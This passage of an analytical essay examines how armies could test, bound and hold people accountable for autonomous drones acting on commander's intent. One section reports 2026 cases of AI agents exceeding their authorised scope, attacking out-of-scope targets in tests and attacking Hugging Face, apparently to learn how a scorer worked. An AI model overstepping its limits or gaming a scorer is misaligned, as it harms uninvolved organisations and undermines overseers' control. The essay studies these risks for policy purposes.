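The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean surprises give an upper bound of about 1 in 100, and lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

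A failure along the way makes the series longer:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

Even a machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of what the requirement allows, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing the test of 3,000 trials without a failure. Manufacturers will therefore be tempted to adjust something after each failure and start again. If the adjustments achieve nothing and the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each new series still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. The army therefore has to count every series, including those that ended in failure.

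Drones that pass testing can still fail regularly when a unit flies many of them. If a brigade flies 200 drones once a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 flights means a failure every five days on average.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials represent the missions the machine will fly. If testers run 30 different situations a hundred times each, and the software behaves the same way every time it meets a given situation, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 independent pieces of evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is then nearly 10 per cent. In simulation, it is easier to add runs than to add situations that nobody has thought of.

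Commanders give lieutenants platoons without first putting them through 3,000 trials. One reason is that they know how earlier lieutenants with the same training turned out. Another is that armies tolerate a lot of error from lieutenants. Lieutenants often misread orders and put their platoons in the wrong field, but somebody can usually correct the mistake. Shattuck's captains would have failed any test that allowed only 1 error in 1,000. That standard makes sense for errors that nobody can reverse, such as firing on friendly troops, but it is far too strict for choosing a place to watch the road from.

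### When the record goes out of date

The 3,000 trials tested one version of the software. Suppose engineers then issue an update with a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes one mission in twenty fail. This adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, to the expected failure rate, which is as much as the highest rate that was still plausible after the trials.

The army can rule out a fault that large, a failure rate of 1 in 20, with 95 per cent confidence after about 60 clean trials of the new version. Ruling out a small fault again takes thousands of trials, unless engineers can show that the update didn't change the relevant part of the software. British policy addresses the problem in general terms. According to *Principles into Practice*, the defence publication JSP 936 requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their life. It is harder to decide how much testing each change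 should trigger.

Drones' test record can be a poor guide to their performance in a new theatre, even if their software hasn't changed. Suppose refugees are on the road in one test mission in a hundred, and the drones make a fatal mistake in one in twenty of those cases. A series of 3,000 trials will contain about 30 such missions, and there is a better than one in five chance that the drones make no fatal mistakes in any of them. If the army then sends the drones to a country where refugees are on the road in 40 per cent of missions, the failure rate will be 0.4 × 0.05, or 1 in 50.

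An adapting enemy is a harder problem still, because he chooses the situations the drones face. A particular arrangement of netting on a lorry might fool the drones but occur by chance only once in 10,000 missions, too rarely for any realistic test to find it. Once the enemy discovers it, he can put it on every lorry. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because it estimates how often failures occur by chance, and the enemy causes them deliberately. It is worth hiring people to attack the system, but if they find no weakness in a month, testers still can't conclude that the failure rate is, say, 1 in 1,000.

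Trust in soldiers goes out of date as well. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) describes trust within a unit as something leaders and teams gain or lose daily, in cycles that follow changes in conditions such as the theatre. A platoon that did well in the desert has to prove itself again in a city. But more trust survives the move than it would with drones, because a lieutenant brings his judgement with him, usually notices that the city is unfamiliar, and can say that he is out of his depth. If the enemy tricks him, he warns the other lieutenants, some of whom might not have fallen for it. Drones with identical software would all fall for the same trick until somebody rewrote the code.

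A software update has no close human equivalent, but replacing a lieutenant with another graduate of the same school is a better comparison than sending him on a two-week course, from which he returns recognisably the same man. After the replacement, the commander would keep his general confidence in the school and start watching the new lieutenant closely.

### Widening freedom task by task

Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, ties mutual trust to competence at the assigned task. That suggests giving a machine freedom in the same way, one task at a time, with the amount of evidence depending on the harm an error could do. For the drones at the river it might look like this (the tolerated rates are invented, and setting them is a job for commanders and lawyers more than engineers):

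| What the drones may do without asking | Serious error | Tolerated rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to watch from | A lost drone | 1 in 20 | about 60 |
| Move between the bridge and the ford | A gap in the defence | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| Strike vehicles in an area people have declared clear | A friendly vehicle hit | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Strike vehicles on a road that civilians use | Civilians killed | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

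Success at one task shouldn't count towards trusting a weapon with another. Flying to the right place 3,000 times is no evidence that a drone can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

Before the drones are given a freedom, they can propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. An officer records his own decision before he sees the proposal, so that it doesn't influence him, and judges compare the two later. This resembles what the doctrine recommends for training subordinates, and it produces evidence from real missions at little extra risk. The drones' freedom would narrow again after a serious failure, an update, a move to a new theatre or a sign that the enemy had found a weakness. Ideally the drones would apply the narrower limits themselves when they detected unfamiliar conditions, though detecting them is difficult and would need its own row in the table.

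The scheme is slow. At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days, and the last row of the table would take more than eight years. An army that updated its software every month and restarted the count each time would never have more than about 300 trials of the current version, so it could never show a rate below 1 in 100. Freezing the software for a year would leave known faults in place and give the enemy a year to study it. Carrying over part of the old record is a compromise, but it depends on engineers judging correctly what each update affects.

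Supervision during the trial period also weakens as the machine improves. An officer who has agreed with the first 2,000 proposals will probably pay less attention to the next one, so his agreement will be weaker evidence that the proposal was sound. Testers could insert a few deliberately wrong proposals in exercises to check whether he is still paying attention.

The stage at which a person approves each strike needs a working radio link. If the enemy jams it before the drones have qualified to attack alone, they can observe the tanks crossing but cannot attack them. The military loss could be as large as a battalion. A commander in that position would be tempted to skip a few rows of the table, and he could argue that, under his own doctrine, he should assume a basic level of trust in new teams when the war is big enough.

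## When a subordinate, human or machine, may depart from its orders

A lieutenant who loses contact with his commander doesn't have to invent a rule for what to do next. The U.S. Army gives him one in its principle of disciplined initiative. As a procedure, it has five steps:

1. Follow the order until it no longer suits the situation. The enemy may have done something unforeseen, a more serious threat may have appeared, or an opportunity may offer a better chance of success than the plan.
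2. Check that a different action would further the higher commander's intent and is worth the disruption to everyone else's plans.
3. If time allows, tell the commander what has changed and recommend an action.
4. If the commander is out of reach, or the chance would pass before he answered, act within his intent.
5. Report as soon as possible.

Besides obtaining permission, the third step lets the commander work out what the change means for the rest of the force and arrange support. When the enemy found the ford, a short radio call would have let the battalion commander keep the artillery from shelling it while the anti-tank team was there.

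Under this procedure, a subordinate who can't decide whether to call his commander or act should act, as long as he can stay within the commander's intent. The Army's 1941 field manual warned that inaction would be censured more severely than an error of judgement. When the radio works, subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander says no.

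A machine can easily send reports, but it has more difficulty recognising that an order no longer suits the situation. The loitering munition that kept circling after the bombers had gone home had no way to recognise this. Some of Shattuck's company commanders also failed to recognise it, and kept to their assigned mission while events next to them endangered the larger aim.

A machine can also depart from an order that still fits. Suppose orders stop fitting in 5 per cent of missions. The German head of training gave this rate of deviation in 1944, but he gave no data, so it is only a plausible figure. Suppose also that the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of the orders that still fit and 90 per cent of those that don't. In 1,000 missions, it would rightly depart from its orders in 45 of the 50 that call for it, and wrongly depart in 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of its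 departures would be mistakes, despite its 90 per cent accuracy. Having the machine ask before it departs would catch many of these mistakes, but this requires a working radio link.

### Disobedience in a good cause

The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) said that Auftragstaktik obliged German officers and non-commissioned officers to do whatever they personally thought the situation required. The Army's current rule is narrower because a subordinate's action must also further the commander's intent.

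The German army rated passivity as a worse mistake than a wrong action, but it limited officers' freedom to depart from orders. Prince Friedrich Karl told a story approving of a general who wanted staff officers to know when to disobey, but he never explained what the order in it was. According to Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, officers still had to obey the intent at all costs, and even advocates of independence such as Generals Wilhelm von Blume and Sigismund von Schlichting warned against making it an absolute law. Sigg found only a thin line between acting in the spirit of an order and exceeding one's authority, so historians struggle to tell which an officer had done. In the winter of 1941–42, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge alternated between rigidly enforcing Hitler's order to halt and allowing retreats to avert disaster.

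Independence can cause trouble even when nobody disobeys. Moshe Dayan's brigades failed to coordinate their movements in Sinai in 1956, and he wrote afterwards that his army's capacity for misadventure was limitless. His orders had left him almost no way to influence the battle.

Time's *100 Hours*, a review of Dayan's campaign diary, adds that Israeli gunners once knocked out eight of their own tanks in five minutes. That is weaker evidence against letting subordinates act independently, because Time attributes such accidents to unmarked tanks and a hurried mobilisation. The campaign also succeeded, with Israel overrunning most of Sinai at a loss of 172 Israeli lives, so Dayan's criticism doesn't show that tighter control would have produced a better overall result.

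Every brigade commander knew that the aim was to reach the Suez Canal quickly, but not what his neighbours were about to do. Drones running identical software could have a similar problem. If six of them guard the bridge, can't communicate, and all detect vehicles at the ford, each may correctly conclude that a drone should cover the ford. All six would then fly there and leave the bridge unguarded. A rule that only the first two may leave would prevent this better than a fuller statement of intent.

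### The evacuation vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues give a machine this kind of freedom in a fictional story. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy anti-aircraft weapons rule out air evacuation. The commander sends the soldier to hospital on an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one off the road, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain.

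The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation".

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its limit, and the commander agrees with the decision. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message has failed to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves, noting that it has exceeded its risk threshold but in service of the larger aim.

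Whether the order authorised the detour depends on what the commander meant by "notify". The commander may have wanted only to know about long detours, and then the vehicle could leave as soon as it had tried to send a message. But people normally make a recommendation to someone who will then decide, which suggests that the vehicle had to wait for an answer. Hepworth and colleagues take this stricter view, since they call the detour "originally unapproved".

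If the stricter view is right, the vehicle needed authority from somewhere other than the order. The American procedure would supply it. The planned route had become impassable, the vehicle had tried to make contact, the detour served the intent to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and nobody else's plan appears to have depended on the route. A human officer has that general authority under the doctrine, but a vehicle has it only if somebody grants it beforehand. The vehicle was certified for this type of mission, but the story doesn't mention whether the certification covered overriding a commander's limit. Hepworth and colleagues write mainly from an Australian perspective, and the contributor to The Forge thinks Australian military law doesn't let human subordinates set guidance aside, which would mean the vehicle had more freedom than a lieutenant.

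American doctrine therefore probably authorised the detour, but it is doubtful that the order alone did. The later approval doesn't settle whether the detour was authorised, because the vehicle had already set off. It shows only that the vehicle had correctly predicted what the commander would want. If the soldier had died on the detour, the decision would have been just as reasonable given the information the vehicle had at the time.

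The 5 per cent limit also has two gaps. First, it doesn't specify whether separate delays add up. If they don't, a vehicle on a one-hour journey, where 5 per cent is three minutes, could take five detours of 4 per cent each and arrive twelve minutes late without having to notify anyone. Second, it sets no maximum delay for when the radio is dead. The argument for a 7 per cent detour could then support one of 70 per cent, unless the vehicle judged for itself that this was too much. The commander could set a second limit, letting the vehicle add up to 15 per cent on its own authority if it can't make contact and requiring it to drive back into radio range before adding more.

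Hepworth and colleagues conclude from this story that machines can show disciplined initiative in a "functionally bounded" form, where Bunker had given only a partial yes. They argue that nobody had programmed the vehicle for this obstacle, and that it put together its own response from basic actions and the commander's intent. But they invented the tree, the detour and the approval, so the story illustrates their idea without testing it. The case is also fairly easy, because the soldier's vital signs streamed to the vehicle throughout and it could check directly whether the delay was doing any harm.

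### The same argument applied to a target

The argument is much weaker when the limit concerns who may be attacked. A hypothetical order to the drones at the river might read: "Attack vehicles heading for the ford if you are at least 95 per cent sure that they are military. If you are less sure, notify me with a recommendation." A lorry approaches, the software rates it 93 per cent likely to be military, and the radio is dead. By the same argument, the drones should attack and report afterwards, because the aim is clear, the commander is out of reach and the shortfall is small.

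That would be a bad decision, for reasons that don't apply to the detour:

- The travel limit served the mission, so the mission's purpose could show when to relax it. The limit on targets protects people whether or not this helps the mission, and an argument from "stop vehicles crossing" will nearly always favour firing.
- The commander could have recalled the vehicle halfway round the tree, but nobody can recall a strike after it hits.
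- The commander chose the travel limit and could change it. No commander can authorise an attack on civilians, either before or after the event.
- The vehicle had separate evidence about the soldier's condition. The drones have only the sensors that produced the doubtful identification.

Both shortfalls are 7 per cent, but their consequences differ. Detours that made a hundred hour-long journeys 7 per cent longer would add seven hours of driving in total. If the software's confidence is accurate, a hundred attacks at 93 per cent would hit about seven non-military vehicles.

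Keeping to the limit can also have terrible consequences, because the lorry may well be carrying troops who will attack the battalion. A human lieutenant might fire at it and turn out to be right. But a rule against attacking doubtful targets would protect very few people if subordinates could ignore it whenever the mission was important.

### Three kinds of limit

Commanders can avoid leaving this choice to the machine by marking each limit before launch according to who may change it:

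| Kind of limit | Example at the river | Who may change it | If the radio is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never attack civilians; attack only what the rules of engagement allow | Nobody on the mission | It holds, even if the mission fails |
| Adjustable only with permission | Leave the bridge standing | The headquarters that set it | It holds, unless that headquarters agreed an exception beforehand |
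| Adjustable for the purpose | Watch the river from beside the mill | The drones | The drones may relax it, and report when they can |

A "fixed" limit is one the subordinate may not depart from during the mission, though senior authorities can still change the rules of engagement between missions. The subordinate needs permission to go below the 95 per cent threshold if it is stricter than the law and those rules require, since a commander might then lower it for a particular fight.

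Three questions help to decide whether a subordinate may adjust a limit: whether the mission's own purpose explains the limit, whether a mistake could be reversed, and whether anyone outside the unit relies on it. The drones can adjust the order to watch from beside the mill because it exists only to help guard the river, they can fly back, and nobody else depends on it. They can't adjust the limit that protects the bridge, because the battalion can withdraw without the bridge, demolition can't be reversed, and the division plans to drive across it.

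One objection is that such a list brings back the detailed rules that commander's intent was supposed to replace. If enemy tanks cross the bridge while the radio is out, drones forbidden to damage it could stand by while the tanks overrun the battalion. A Prussian officer in the same position might have blown up the bridge and answered for it later.

Commanders could avoid some of these cases by giving conditional permission in advance. Hepworth and colleagues describe Devitt's earlier proposal for "advanced control directives", inspired by the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. With the division's agreement, the battalion commander might write, "If more than ten tanks have crossed and you have been unable to reach me for five minutes, destroy the bridge." Like an Aegis doctrine statement, such a directive covers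 only cases that somebody thought of. But the commander needs directives only for the limits that require permission, and the drones can still choose their own methods within the other limits.

The drones should treat any unmarked limit as one they need permission to cross. They also shouldn't be able to reclassify limits themselves, because then none of their limits would be fixed.

### When the link goes down

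Designers also have to choose what a machine does by default when it loses contact. The main options are to stop, return, continue as ordered, or use wider discretion. Each can go wrong, and each gives the enemy a different reason to jam the radio:

| Default | Evacuation vehicle at the tree | Drones at the river | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The soldier waits without surgery | They land and stop guarding | A way to halt them |
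| Return | The soldier goes back into the battle | They leave the river open | A way to send them home |
| Continue as ordered | The tree still blocks the route | They stay at the bridge while the enemy uses the ford | Machines that follow an outdated order |
| Widen discretion | It takes the detour | They can cover the ford | A choice of when they act unsupervised |

A vehicle carrying supplies could stop and wait safely, but if it were carrying a dying soldier, the delay could be fatal. An aircraft can't hover or circle indefinitely, so it can at most pause briefly before landing or returning.

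American doctrine supports wider discretion because it expects subordinates to pursue the commander's intent when communications fail. The U.S. Army's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked anything nearby that looked German or Italian, tore down communication lines and set up roadblocks. The defenders received reports of up to ten times the real number of attackers.

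The Army chose this case because it went well, so it doesn't show how often such freedom goes wrong. The case also relied on soldiers' ability to recognise what belonged to the enemy. A drone with the same freedom might mistake a farmer's tractor for a military vehicle and attack it.

A better default when the link goes down is to give the drones more freedom to move and less freedom to attack. They may leave the bridge to watch the ford, but may attack only in an area that people have already declared clear, and only until that judgement is too old. The enemy can still get some vehicles across by jamming the link, but he can't use jamming to make the drones attack doubtful targets near a village.

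The Army's rule of acting unless the commander objects also needs care with machines, because when the enemy is jamming the radio, silence may mean only that his objection was blocked. If he would object to one proposal in ten and jamming stops half of his replies, one proposal in twenty goes ahead against his wishes. That might be tolerable for choosing where to watch from, but a machine should wait for an explicit yes before any strike that needs permission.

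The machine must also decide how long to keep trying. The evacuation vehicle gave up almost immediately to save time, although the soldier was stable. Designers could set a minimum wait for each kind of decision, with longer waits for irreversible actions.

### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

These arrangements help only if the machine keeps to its limits. The 2026 evidence from AI agents, language-model programs that carry out long tasks on computers, gives good reason to doubt that the machine always would.

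In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its concern was probably serious, but the decision alone doesn't show how often or how badly the model overstepped.

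AISI tested a pre-release version of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It attacked targets outside its scope without anyone asking it to in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

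Other cases involved real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

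These cases were very different from the detour round the tree. The evacuation vehicle relaxed a limit that the commander could have relaxed, did so to serve the commander's purpose, and reported it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test, and the attack served no purpose their operators had set.

The evidence applies mainly to proposals in which a language model interprets a commander's intent and plans how to carry it out. Such a model may well have had similar training, which rewards completing tasks, and an enemy would constantly put obstacles in its way. The evidence has little bearing on a Harpy or an Aegis ship, because those systems run on fixed rules and can't plan a way round them.

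The rates don't carry over to weapons, though. AISI's testers had switched off safeguards, and in all these tests hacking was part of the assigned work. A drone also has far fewer possible actions than an agent on a computer network. In the misconfigured tests, the models may have been wrong about where the boundary lay. That is a different fault from ignoring a known boundary, though in a weapon either would do people the same harm.

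Engineers can enforce some limits outside the planning software. For example, a simple separate device that the planning software cannot alter could keep a drone's weapon locked unless the drone is inside a permitted area during permitted hours. This works for coordinates and times but not for a rule against attacking civilians, because applying that rule requires interpreting sensor data. The evidence from software agents is therefore most worrying for limits like this one, which are the hardest to enforce separately.

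Armies testing these weapons should score compliance with each kind of limit separately, because a test that counted every departure from orders as a failure would penalise the evacuation vehicle for its detour. They should also include some missions that the machine can complete only by breaking a fixed limit, and give it full marks if it abandons the mission and reports why.

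## Who is responsible when a weapon acts on a commander's intent

Suppose the drones at the river stay within every limit in their orders but still attack a bus at the ford because their software has classified it as a troop carrier. Investigators would want to know who should have prevented the attack. If an anti-tank team had fired on the bus, investigators could start with the lieutenant in charge of the team.

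### How a commander and a subordinate divide responsibility

In mission command, the commander answers for the intent and the decision to delegate, and the subordinate answers for the method. According to the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and his role is to make decisions and lead. He can delegate some of those decisions, but he still answers for the ones he makes himself.

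The battalion commander would be at fault for the bus if he had told the lieutenant to fire on anything that moved, had picked a lieutenant he knew to be reckless, or had heard that refugees were on the road and kept it to himself. The lieutenant would be at fault if he had binoculars and didn't use them. Both could be at fault, since blaming one doesn't undo what the other did wrong.

The lieutenant's responsibility matters before the shot as well as after it. He has to decide whether this vehicle is a lawful target at this moment, and knowing he will have to answer for the shot gives him a reason to look carefully. Software can do some of the looking, but a court can't hold it responsible. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the chair of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons thought members might agree that the laws of war impose obligations on states,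 parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines".

### Who takes over the lieutenant's part

The simplest answer is that the commander takes over the responsibility, because he chose to send the drones much as an artillery officer chooses where to send shells. The best objection is that he may not have been able to foresee or prevent what they did. S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act. A commander whose radio is dead doesn't know about the bus and can't call off the attack. If he takes the blame anyway, he becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when the rest of the system fails.

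Automatic blame also fails to distinguish careful commanders from careless ones. Suppose a brigade commander flies 200 drones once a day for six months, and each flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing civilians by mistake. Those 36,000 flights would produce three or four such incidents on average. The chance of having none would be only about 3 per cent, so nearly every commander would finish the tour guilty.

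Criminal law makes a superior liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But that rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. So a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, which is much harder if the commander made an honest mistake.

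Alternatively, responsibility could spread to the people who designed, tested and approved the weapon. The Patriot shootdowns support this, because designers had written the rules years earlier and testing had revealed one of the faults. Devitt also mentions a civilian model: legislation Australia was considering would make the company that makes a self-driving car's software liable for accidents while the software is driving.

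However, when hundreds of people share responsibility, each person's share can be too small to matter. The programmer met the specification, the tester ran the agreed tests, and the official approved a weapon that had passed them, but none of them had heard of the ford. Devitt thinks the car is a poor model because the use of force in war is a political act, and other countries need to be able to connect it to particular people. Although a company can pay compensation for the bus, it didn't decide to fight there.

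The third answer is that nobody takes over the lieutenant's part, which is called a responsibility gap or accountability gap. Hepworth and colleagues reject this, arguing that a hierarchy of people always makes the decisions that lead to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. People do make those decisions, but that doesn't settle who was at fault, because an inquiry could trace every decision that put the drones over the ford and find each one reasonable.

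The same gap in responsibility can arise between people. If the enemy had painted the bus green and mounted a dummy gun on it, a careful lieutenant might have fired, and nobody on his side would deserve blame. So the machine creates a new gap only where a lieutenant with the same information would have been careless to fire. If the drones' images clearly showed children at the windows, a lieutenant who fired would face a court martial, but if the drones fired, there might be no one to try.

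In all of these cases, the state is still responsible under international law for what its armed forces do. That can lead to an apology and compensation for the families, but it gives no one a personal reason to double-check.

### Human control and human command

One response is to insist that a person stays close enough to each use of force to answer for it. This is the idea behind meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four things that most definitions have in common:

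- The operator has enough training, and gets clear enough information, to make informed decisions.
- The operator can change, stop or veto what the system does, and has time to understand the situation first.
- Engineers have designed and tested the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- A framework of accountability covers the system from its design to its retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues think that requiring human control defeats the purpose of autonomy. An operator who has to watch and be able to step in brings back the delay and dependence on a radio link that autonomy was supposed to remove. They write that it seems "paradoxical" to field autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy requirements for human control.

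Hepworth and colleagues' alternative, meaningful human command, applies mission command to the machine. The commander sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts on its own within them. Accountability moves from the individual operator to the military unit, with its training, procedures and chain of command. They argue that this is closer to how armies already allocate responsibility.

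The argument from jamming works against only one of the four elements, the power to intervene. Training, testing and a framework of accountability don't need a radio link, and meaningful human command requires all three too. The disagreement is about intervention, and there the argument is strong, because requiring that an operator always be able to stop the machine would in effect ban its use wherever the enemy can jam.

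But without that power, there may be no person who judged the particular attack. The battalion commander had thought about the withdrawal, the bridge and the tanks, but not about a bus at the ford. Grant didn't judge Sherman's individual attacks either, but that isn't considered a failure of command, because Sherman's officers did. Mission command lets a general leave these judgments to subordinates, and the machine replaces those subordinates.

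Hepworth and colleagues also envisage a machine that breaks its task into parts and delegates them to other machines. The drone that attacks the bus might then be acting on an instruction from a second drone, which had interpreted an instruction from a third. The commander's words would have been interpreted several times before the attack, and no person would have seen the intermediate interpretations.

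Moving accountability to the unit doesn't solve this. Retraining a unit's staff or taking away its drones may well prevent the next mistake, but a unit can't stand trial. People who know the unit will be held responsible also have less reason to speak up about a plan they doubt.

### Advance control directives

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command", which Hepworth and colleagues later gave a different meaning. She looks for the missing judgement in decisions people make before the weapon acts. Her model is the advance care directive, which lets doctors act on a decision the patient made calmly, perhaps months before. An advance control directive would similarly let a weapon act on an earlier human decision when people can't supervise it because it moves too fast, moves too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or has lost contact.

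The document comes at the end of a long process. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts rehearse the mission with the system. They slow down fast engagements so that people can examine each decision, and speed up long, dull patrols so that people stay awake. Devitt then suggests nine items for the directive. The entries for the river are invented:

| Item | Possible entry for the drones at the river |
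|---|---|
| Description of the system | Six drones, 90 minutes' flight each, cameras unreliable in fog |
| Conditions it is cleared for | Open ground in daylight, not under trees |
| Authorised missions and parameters | Guard the river until noon; attack tanks on the bridge road |
| Legal obligations and governance | The law of armed conflict and current rules of engagement |
| Commander's goals, values and risk preferences | "The withdrawal matters more than losing drones" |
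| Lines of responsibility | Maker: built-in functions. Commander: behaviour he authorised |
| Safety procedures | Weapons stay locked over the village |
| Damaged machines | Erase the memory of any drone that comes down across the river |
| Records | Keep the images and confidence level for every attack |

The commander in charge of preparing the directive signs it and needs to know the system in detail. Devitt suggests, as a general rule, that a higher commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for each system's deployment. Senior leaders would get a summary of the main decision points.

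After the attack on the bus, investigators could compare the directive with the drones' records. If the directive forbade attacks at the ford, the drones violated it, and the inquiry should turn to the people who built and tested them. If it permitted attacks there, the signatory has to explain why. The directive also shows what the signatory knew about the cameras and the trees. It therefore provides much of the information an inquiry loses when there is no lieutenant to question.

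A signature doesn't prove that the signer understood the document. Lawyers give more weight to a care directive when the patient had several well-informed conversations with doctors, and Devitt says the same should apply to commanders. A commander who was given only some of the facts hasn't really authorised anything. An officer who signs forty directives in an afternoon probably hasn't read them, so it would make sense to attach the rehearsal records.

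Devitt cites a "wealth of evidence" that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have been of some use, for example with dementia patients. Battles, like illnesses, change quickly. But Devitt argues that engineers can restrict a machine to a few well-understood functions, which nobody can do with a dying patient.

A larger difference is that the patient signs for his or her own body, while the commander signs for other people's. The passengers on the bus agreed to nothing, so the commander's signature can show who decided, but it can't make the decision acceptable in the way a patient's consent does.

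The hardest case is a directive that doesn't mention the ford. If the drones may fill the gap from the commander's intent, nobody judged the attack, and the inquiry still has to settle who is responsible. If anything unmentioned is forbidden, a person has judged every kind of attack the drones can make, but the directive has become a detailed order. Devitt mostly accepts this. The commander's intent takes up one of the nine rows, and she expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people, and the machines to carry out predetermined sequences of action.

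### What the law requires of those who plan an attack

Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses the duty of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. (The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles.)

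A commander can judge some of this before launch. He knows how much it matters to stop the tanks, so he can estimate the military advantage, and he can check the bridge road and the mill. But he can't weigh the harm to people who turn up later at a place he didn't consider. The broader his intent, the more places and times it covers, and the less his judgement at six in the morning applies to an attack at nine.

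Responsibility depends largely on what counts as "an attack". If the whole morning at the river is one attack, the commander decided on it when he launched the drones. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to decide on each one, and under a broad intent nobody has. The first reading seems reasonable for a salvo at one column of tanks. It becomes harder to defend as the drones get more time, ground and freedom, because a person could then satisfy the law with one judgement about an entire campaign.

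The protocol also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. A lieutenant who sees the children at the windows can shout to his team to stop. With the link down, only the drones can detect the bus, so their designers have to make them able to recognise one and abort. If the designers can't do this, the commander should treat that as a reason not to let the drones attack there.

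An advance control directive fits these rules better than a commander's intent alone, because it records what someone judged about targets, places and times. It doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. The earlier proposal to let drones move freely but attack only in areas that people have recently declared clear would divide the judgement similarly.

### The Pentagon's wording

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints consistent with commander and operator intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

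Despite the resemblance to mission command, the intentions here are mostly limits of time and place, which a Harpy can satisfy without understanding why it is hunting radars. The fallback is also stricter than disciplined initiative. If drones could no longer keep an engagement within the commander's constraints and jamming prevented them from contacting anyone, they would have to stop, whereas a lieutenant might continue and report later. The evacuation vehicle could still detour around a tree, since that isn't an engagement.

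The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, which leaves responsibility with people, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Both meaningful human command and an advance control directive could therefore comply, depending on what "appropriate" means. The 2023 wording may be out of date, because the Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating its policy passed in early September 2026.

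### The United Nations talks

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the phrase comes right after a rule that armies may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. ThePrint described the phrase in March 2026 as a measure to ensure compliance with the law when weapons select and engage targets without human intervention.

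The phrase could support either side of the argument about control and command. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asks whether people can exercise judgement and control more indirectly in some situations, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, a signed directive might be enough to count as judgement and control, and perhaps even a statement of intent, but otherwise neither would be enough.

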